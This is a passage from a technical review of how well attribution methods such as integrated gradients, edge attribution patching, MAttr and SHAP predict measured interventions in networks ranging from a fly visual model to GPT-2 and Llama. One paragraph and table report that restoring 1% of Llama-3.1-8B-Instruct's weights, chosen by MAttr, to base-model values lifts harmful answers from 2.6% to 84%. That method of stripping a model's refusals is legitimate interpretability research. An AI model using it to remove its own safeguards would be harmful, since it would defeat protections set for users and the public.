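Some tests compare attributions with the causes that produced the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common complaint in biology. When a model predicts an outcome from both a regulator gene and the target gene it controls, standard methods often credit the target, although biologists would like to know about the regulator.

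Their causal version of integrated gradients changes the path so that the inputs influence each other on the way from the baseline. Suppose the model's output is $x_2$, and in the world $x_2$ equals $0.8x_1$ plus other influences. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), ordinary integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The causal version moves 0.8 of the credit to $x_1$ and leaves 0.2 with $x_2$. This correctly predicts the effect of changing $x_1$ in the world, but not the effect of changing only $x_1$ in the model's input, which is zero because the model ignores $x_1$.

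Michiels and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known causal graph. For variables with no causes of their own, the causal version ranked the effects almost perfectly and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. But the model was a linear regression, for which integrated gradients exactly predicts the effect of changing any set of inputs. An attribution that was perfectly faithful to the model therefore scored poorly on this test.

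Michiels and colleagues say their method is true to the data and not meant for debugging a model, so the method isn't at fault. On real cells exposed to interferon, a signal the body uses against viruses, their method ranked the responsive regulators higher, while integrated gradients did better at finding genes whose activity had changed. Both are reasonable things to look for in a cell, but neither ranking shows which genes the network relied on.

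### Which methods start with an advantage

In most of these tests, the procedure resembles the way some methods calculate their scores:

| Test | What it favours by design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | Single removal | The scores are the measured effects |
| Remove-and-keep with zeros | Methods with a baseline of zero | Test and scores use the same replacement |
| Circuit benchmark, either metric | Patching estimates that use counterfactual prompts | Test and scores use the same replacement |
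| CPR | Rankings that omit components opposing the answer | Overshoot raises the score |
| CMD | Rankings that include those components | Overshoot counts as an error |
| InterpBench | Activation patching and its estimates | Training shaped the circuit by swapping activations |
| Hand-built networks with a capped output | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Plain gradients are zero where the output is flat |
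| Completeness | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | They pass by construction |
| Randomised weights | Any method that is sensitive to the weights | The scores only have to change |
| The data's causal graph | Methods that receive the graph | The correct answers come from the same graph |
| Certified Interventional Fidelity | Whatever the chosen score favours | It measures certainty, not the quality of the score |

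## Which attributions agree best with measured interventions?

The fairest way to compare attribution methods is to measure the effect of every intervention of a given type, then check each method's scores against those effects. This usually takes too much computation for the connections of a large language model, but it is feasible for flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system.

### Every connection in a fly's visual system

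Flyvis is a recurrent network that estimates motion from video. Its wiring comes from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in a fly's brain. The model has about 45,000 neurons, but all the connections from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength, so it has only 604 strengths. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) intervened on each strength in ten trained copies of the model and measured how the motion estimate changed for two films, a moving grating and a grating whose contrast flips so that the motion seems to reverse.

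Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with zero, with its average over other films (the "held-out mean"), or with its signal during the other test film. He then calculated scores by edge attribution patching and integrated gradients, in versions built for each replacement. If $M$ is the motion estimate, $w_j$ the strength of connection $j$, $x$ the input to the neurons and $r_j$ the replacement signal, the edge attribution patching score is

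$$\text{score}_j = w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \nabla_x M \cdot r_j .$$

The first term estimates the effect of removing the original signal, and the second subtracts the estimated effect of adding the replacement. If the replacement is zero, only the first term remains.

The table averages the results over both films. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random one of the 20 connections with the largest measured effects above a random one of the others. The last column gives the share of those 20 connections that the method also ranks in its top 20.

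| Method | Scores built for | Effects measured with | Spearman | AUROC | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Edge attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.696 | 0.936 | 47% |
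| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.065 | 0.918 | 44% |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.475 | 0.947 | 51% |

Scores built for the wrong replacement still identify many of the important connections, but their ranking of all 604 is almost unrelated to the measured ranking. A score built for replacement with zero also counts the steady part of a connection's signal, which replacement with the mean leaves in place. Matching the score to the replacement also raised the correlation from 0.132 to 0.783 among the connections with the largest effects, so noise among the many tiny effects isn't the main cause of the low correlations.

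The replacement mattered more than the method, but edge attribution patching also had the higher rank correlation whenever the replacement matched. With signals from the other film, its correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.38 for integrated gradients. Dhawan's version of integrated gradients changes all 604 strengths together, so its scores include interactions between connections, as those of EAP-IG do. Edge attribution patching takes its slopes with every other connection intact, as in an intervention that changes just one connection.

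Ranking connections by integrated gradients or edge attribution patching does not give a small working circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still reproduced its original motion estimates on at least six of eight film clips. With integrated gradients, this took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. With edge attribution patching, it took all 604, although that method had better predicted the effects of intervening on single connections. Ranking by those measured effects also took 320, so an attribution that predicted them perfectly would still not give a small circuit.

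A much smaller circuit seemed to work when Dhawan replaced the missing signals with their averages on the same film. With these averages, a search that added one connection at a time succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of the 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so in the other 13, the information about the film must have come from the averages.

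These results are also specific to particular trained copies. In a related search, a small set of cell types preserved the direction preferences of the fly's motion-detecting cells in 25 of 50 copies with the same wiring. The search failed in the other 25.

### Learning the scores

If single effects don't show which components work together, we can train the scores on groups of components instead. Arora and colleagues do this with Matryoshka attribution, or MAttr. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size $k$ and a pair of contrasting prompts, then turns each score $s_c$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

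$$\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + b_k), \qquad \sum_c \alpha_c = k .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $b_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and $k = 2$, $b_k$ is zero and the weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Each component then outputs $\alpha_c$ times its normal output plus $1 - \alpha_c$ times its output on the contrasting prompt. The gradient of the logit difference shows how to adjust the scores so that the model's output favors the right answer more strongly. Because $k$ keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size, with the smaller circuits nested inside the larger ones.

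Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the method's average first update is approximately an integrated-gradients score minus the mean score of all components, with extra weight on the middle of the path. Later updates depend on which other components currently have high scores.

The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for attention heads and whole MLPs. CPR is the benchmark's measure of how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer. Arora and colleagues add compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count more.

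| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Patching one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Gradient × difference (attribution patching) | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Most of MAttr's lead on CPR comes from training, since a version that never updated its scores reached only 1.33. MAttr also leads the benchmark's public leaderboard for connections, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. But its training rewards almost the same quantity that CPR measures, including overshoot, and MAttr did badly on CMD, which penalises overshoot. MAttr is therefore good at finding components that can do a task, but this doesn't show how the full model does it.

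Patching one component at a time measures real effects and takes 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, but it gave worse circuits than AttnLRP, which takes at most about a thousand backward passes. This agrees with the result in the fly model. Patching in the opposite direction, restoring one component at a time during a run on the contrasting prompt, gave a CPR of 0.28, about the same as a random ranking. Restoring one component does little if the answer needs several at once.

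Of the methods here, RelP is the closest to a frozen model, but it adds relevance propagation for the MLPs. AttnLRP did much better than RelP by also sending credit through the queries and keys. The frozen version did better in the BERT experiments, which removed one word at a time, whereas the tests here keep a whole circuit and replace everything else.

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark to smaller components and more tasks. On eight tasks with individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, MAttr's CPR averaged 6.2, compared with 1.6 for AttnLRP and 1.5 for both integrated gradients and gradient times difference. Integrated gradients scored highest on compactness at 0.60, followed by MAttr at 0.56, AttnLRP at 0.54 and gradient times difference at 0.48. Training MAttr more often on small circuits raised its compactness to 0.62 but lowered its CPR to 3.9.

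Gradient times difference does far better on neurons than on whole components. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods differed from MAttr mainly on whole MLPs and hardly at all on attention heads. Replacing an entire MLP is a large change, which first-order estimates approximate poorly.

Arora and colleagues also tested attributions to weights. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which usually refuses harmful requests, with the base model it came from, and looked for the 1% of weights most responsible for the refusals. They trained MAttr using a language model to judge the answers, and used the same objective for expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples a random point on the path for each example. They then restored the selected weights to their base-model values.

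| Model | Harmful answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 74.7 |
| 1% restored, chosen by expected gradients | 59.5 | 47.5 |
| 1% restored, chosen by MAttr | 84.0 | 71.7 |

Both rows use the same intervention on the same number of weights, so they compare the two rankings directly. MAttr found weights that affect refusal and little else. The weights found by expected gradients also affect refusal, but restoring them damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

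### Two studies of learned features that seem to disagree

Two studies from October 2026 compare attributions with probes on learned features. A probe is a small model that uses another model's activations to predict a label or that model's output. In one study, a probe's weights predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than integrated gradients did. In the other, gradients predicted it far better than probes did.

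In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values, using GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the features at the last token whether a film review was positive. They kept 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. They then raised each of these features at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

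| Scores | Spearman, size of effect | Spearman, direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe: SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × difference | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient × difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three attributions of the linear probe are identical, as they must be for a linear function. Their failure on direction has a simple explanation, which the paper's formulas imply. Xie and Al-Moubayed average each feature's score over 2,000 reviews, and for a linear probe the average is

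$$\text{score}_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \bar b_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in those reviews and $\bar b_j$ its average in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from random parts of the same dataset, so the difference between them is mostly sampling noise. If a feature has a weight of +2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.52, its score is −0.04, even though raising the feature makes the probe more confident that the review is positive. The sign is close to a coin flip.

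The intervention always raised the feature, and the linear probe predicts an effect equal to the weight times the increase. The weight is therefore the attribution that matches this intervention, much like the matched scores in the fly model. The noise may also help explain why SHAP did better on size. SHAP values tend to be larger for features with larger or more variable activations, and Xie and Al-Moubayed raised features in proportion to their typical activation.

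Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scoring each review separately, which avoids the cancellation, better captured the direction of effects. When they ablated features that were active in a review, the separate SHAP scores for the linear probe had an average correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects, which is still weak, against −0.31 for the averaged scores. They also warn that agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right, because SHAP and the gradient methods agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe) than with the measured effects.

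In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits where they knew which change should matter. They added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from a review, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations changed. SHAP did so fairly well for additions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but was near chance for deletions, at 0.52. They suggest this is because a deletion changes many features slightly. Position could matter too, because they read the features at the last token, which comes right after the added phrase, while a deleted word may be much earlier.

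In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. They attribute the language model's log-probability of the answer to these features. Their gradient estimate, $\alpha$, is attribution patching averaged over prompts.

The probe is a linear regression of the log-probability on one feature's score at the last token. Its prediction, $\rho$, is the regression slope times the average change in that score.

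When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. Results this far below 50% suggest a systematic cause, and the scoring is partly responsible. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as an error, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is active only at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, 29% to 37% of the selected features had an appreciable gradient estimate but a probe prediction of practically zero. In Llama the share was only 4%, yet the probe still got just 35% of the signs right.

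Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The first, $s$, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts instead of the model's average local slope. The second, $c$, comes from other activations that vary with the feature. If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a regression on the first gives a slope of 1, although changing the first alone does nothing. The third, $e$, appears when an edit tends to be larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This can happen in ablation but not when we add the same amount on every prompt.

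No amount of observational data would solve this problem in general, because two models can give the same outputs on every collected prompt and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activations in a direction those prompts never cover. Gradients help because they are computed from the model's internals.

### What explains the conflict

The type of intervention doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Guo and colleagues also raised and lowered features by small amounts, and the gradient estimate was closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope for all 380 pairs of feature and task. The median ratio of measured effect to gradient estimate was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate also became unreliable for most pairs. Conversely,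 Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a small ablation test on 20 features. The linear probe's weights again predicted the direction of the effect better than SHAP, with correlations of 0.45 and −0.16, although neither correlation would be significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

Feature selection partly explains why some probes did better than others. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose features that were often active at the last token and changed them only there, so their probe could detect every feature they tested. Many of the features that Guo and colleagues ablated were active only where the probe couldn't detect them. But those 380 pairs were selected using the probe's slopes, and gradients still did better every time.

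The two studies' results probably differ because they take gradients of different functions. Xie and Al-Moubayed compute gradients and SHAP values for a probe that predicts whether a review is positive, then compare these scores with changes in GPT-2's choice of words. Guo and colleagues take gradients of the language model itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test the method that performed best in Guo and colleagues' study, so the results don't contradict each other. The studies also use different probes, and a probe that uses all the features at once can separate the effects of correlated features better than one that uses a single feature.

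A direct test would be to calculate the gradient of GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" with respect to the same 116 features. The second study suggests that this gradient would agree better with measured interventions than the probe's weights do, at least for small changes.

The choice of score also affects which features someone would use for steering. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues tested whether each score identified the feature with the largest measured effect among a group of candidates. The gradient estimate did so 16 times, the statistic they had used to choose the candidates three times, and the probe's slope once.

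### Annotated subjects instead of interventions

Comparisons of closed-form methods often use human annotations instead of measured effects. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The attributions explain the difference between the two verbs' logits, and a method does well if it scores the verb's subject highest.

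ALTI-Logit, one of the methods, begins with the same sum as direct logit attribution. It splits each attention layer's contribution among the tokens, with attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, and then traces how earlier layers mixed information between positions. It doesn't trace MLP contributions any further back. The table shows the average of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, so 1 means that a subject token always ranked first.

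| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relevance propagation, attention frozen | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Size of gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, including on larger versions of both models. The paper has no explanation for the reversal, since the models have mostly similar parts.

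The annotations may not match the words a model relies on. In the paper's example, "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb "love" also shows that the officers are plural. A model could get the number from "love". A faithful attribution would then credit that word, but the test would count this as a mistake. Replacing "love" with "loves" and measuring the change in the logits would show whether the model uses it.

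The results also depend on accurate annotations. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's result on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Edits to a reasoning model

Reasoning models write long answers before reaching a conclusion, and the wording changes from run to run, which makes effects hard to compare. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* by keeping the response fixed. They gave Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. They then compared each model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at every point in the same response.

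To find where the suggestion acts, Im and colleagues trained a small network to add a vector to the residual stream at each token, halfway through the model. These edits were meant to make a run without the suggestion give the same probabilities as a run with it, or the reverse. For the DeepSeek model, the edits closed about 48% of the gap between the two runs. Im and colleagues scored each edit's contribution with integrated gradients, then removed edits one at a time and measured how much the gap widened.

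In each response, they tested the five edits with the largest absolute scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The length of each edit's vector, which requires no attribution, correlated with those effects at 0.36 and 0.53. Integrated gradients therefore adds useful information, but less than its own correlations suggest. Mixing the top edits with random ones also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because the method only has to separate two rather different groups.

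This test covers only the added vectors, not the words of the prompt or the model's original activations. Im and colleagues followed it up in the unmodified models. Many of the highest scores were on whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question, and patching the original activations at those positions carried over a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The scores had therefore identified positions where the model holds relevant information, but the experiment didn't compare integrated gradients with another attribution method.

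### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Intervention | Methods | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhawan | Replace one connection's signal | Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | Edge attribution patching, if built for the same replacement |
| Dhawan | Keep only the top connections | The same two, and measured single effects | Integrated gradients and measured effects, tied at 320 connections |
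| Arora and colleagues | Keep the top heads and MLPs | MAttr, AttnLRP, RelP, gradients, single patches | MAttr, then AttnLRP and integrated gradients among the methods in the table |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Raise one feature at the last token | Probe weights, and SHAP and gradients of the probe | Probe weights on direction, SHAP and integrated gradients on size |
| Guo and colleagues | Ablate or steer one feature | Gradient of the language model, probe | Gradient of the language model |
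| *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* | None (annotated subjects) | ALTI-Logit, relevance propagation, gradients | ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, AttnLRP on Llama |
| Im and colleagues | Remove one learned edit | Integrated gradients, length of the edit | Integrated gradients |

Of these studies, only the one by Arora and colleagues compares closed-form attributions of a whole language model with other methods on the same interventions. The tests of Layer-wise Target Propagation made this comparison for input tokens but did not include AttnLRP. For learned features, neither October study includes the edge weights of an attribution graph, and the only closed-form scores are those of a linear probe, for which the formula and the gradient are the same.

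Dhawan didn't test a closed-form method on the fly model, but the model would suit such a test because its equations are known and he has measured all 604 single-connection effects. The steady-state formula for cutting a connection, applied with the model's nonlinear parts frozen, could be compared directly with edge attribution patching.
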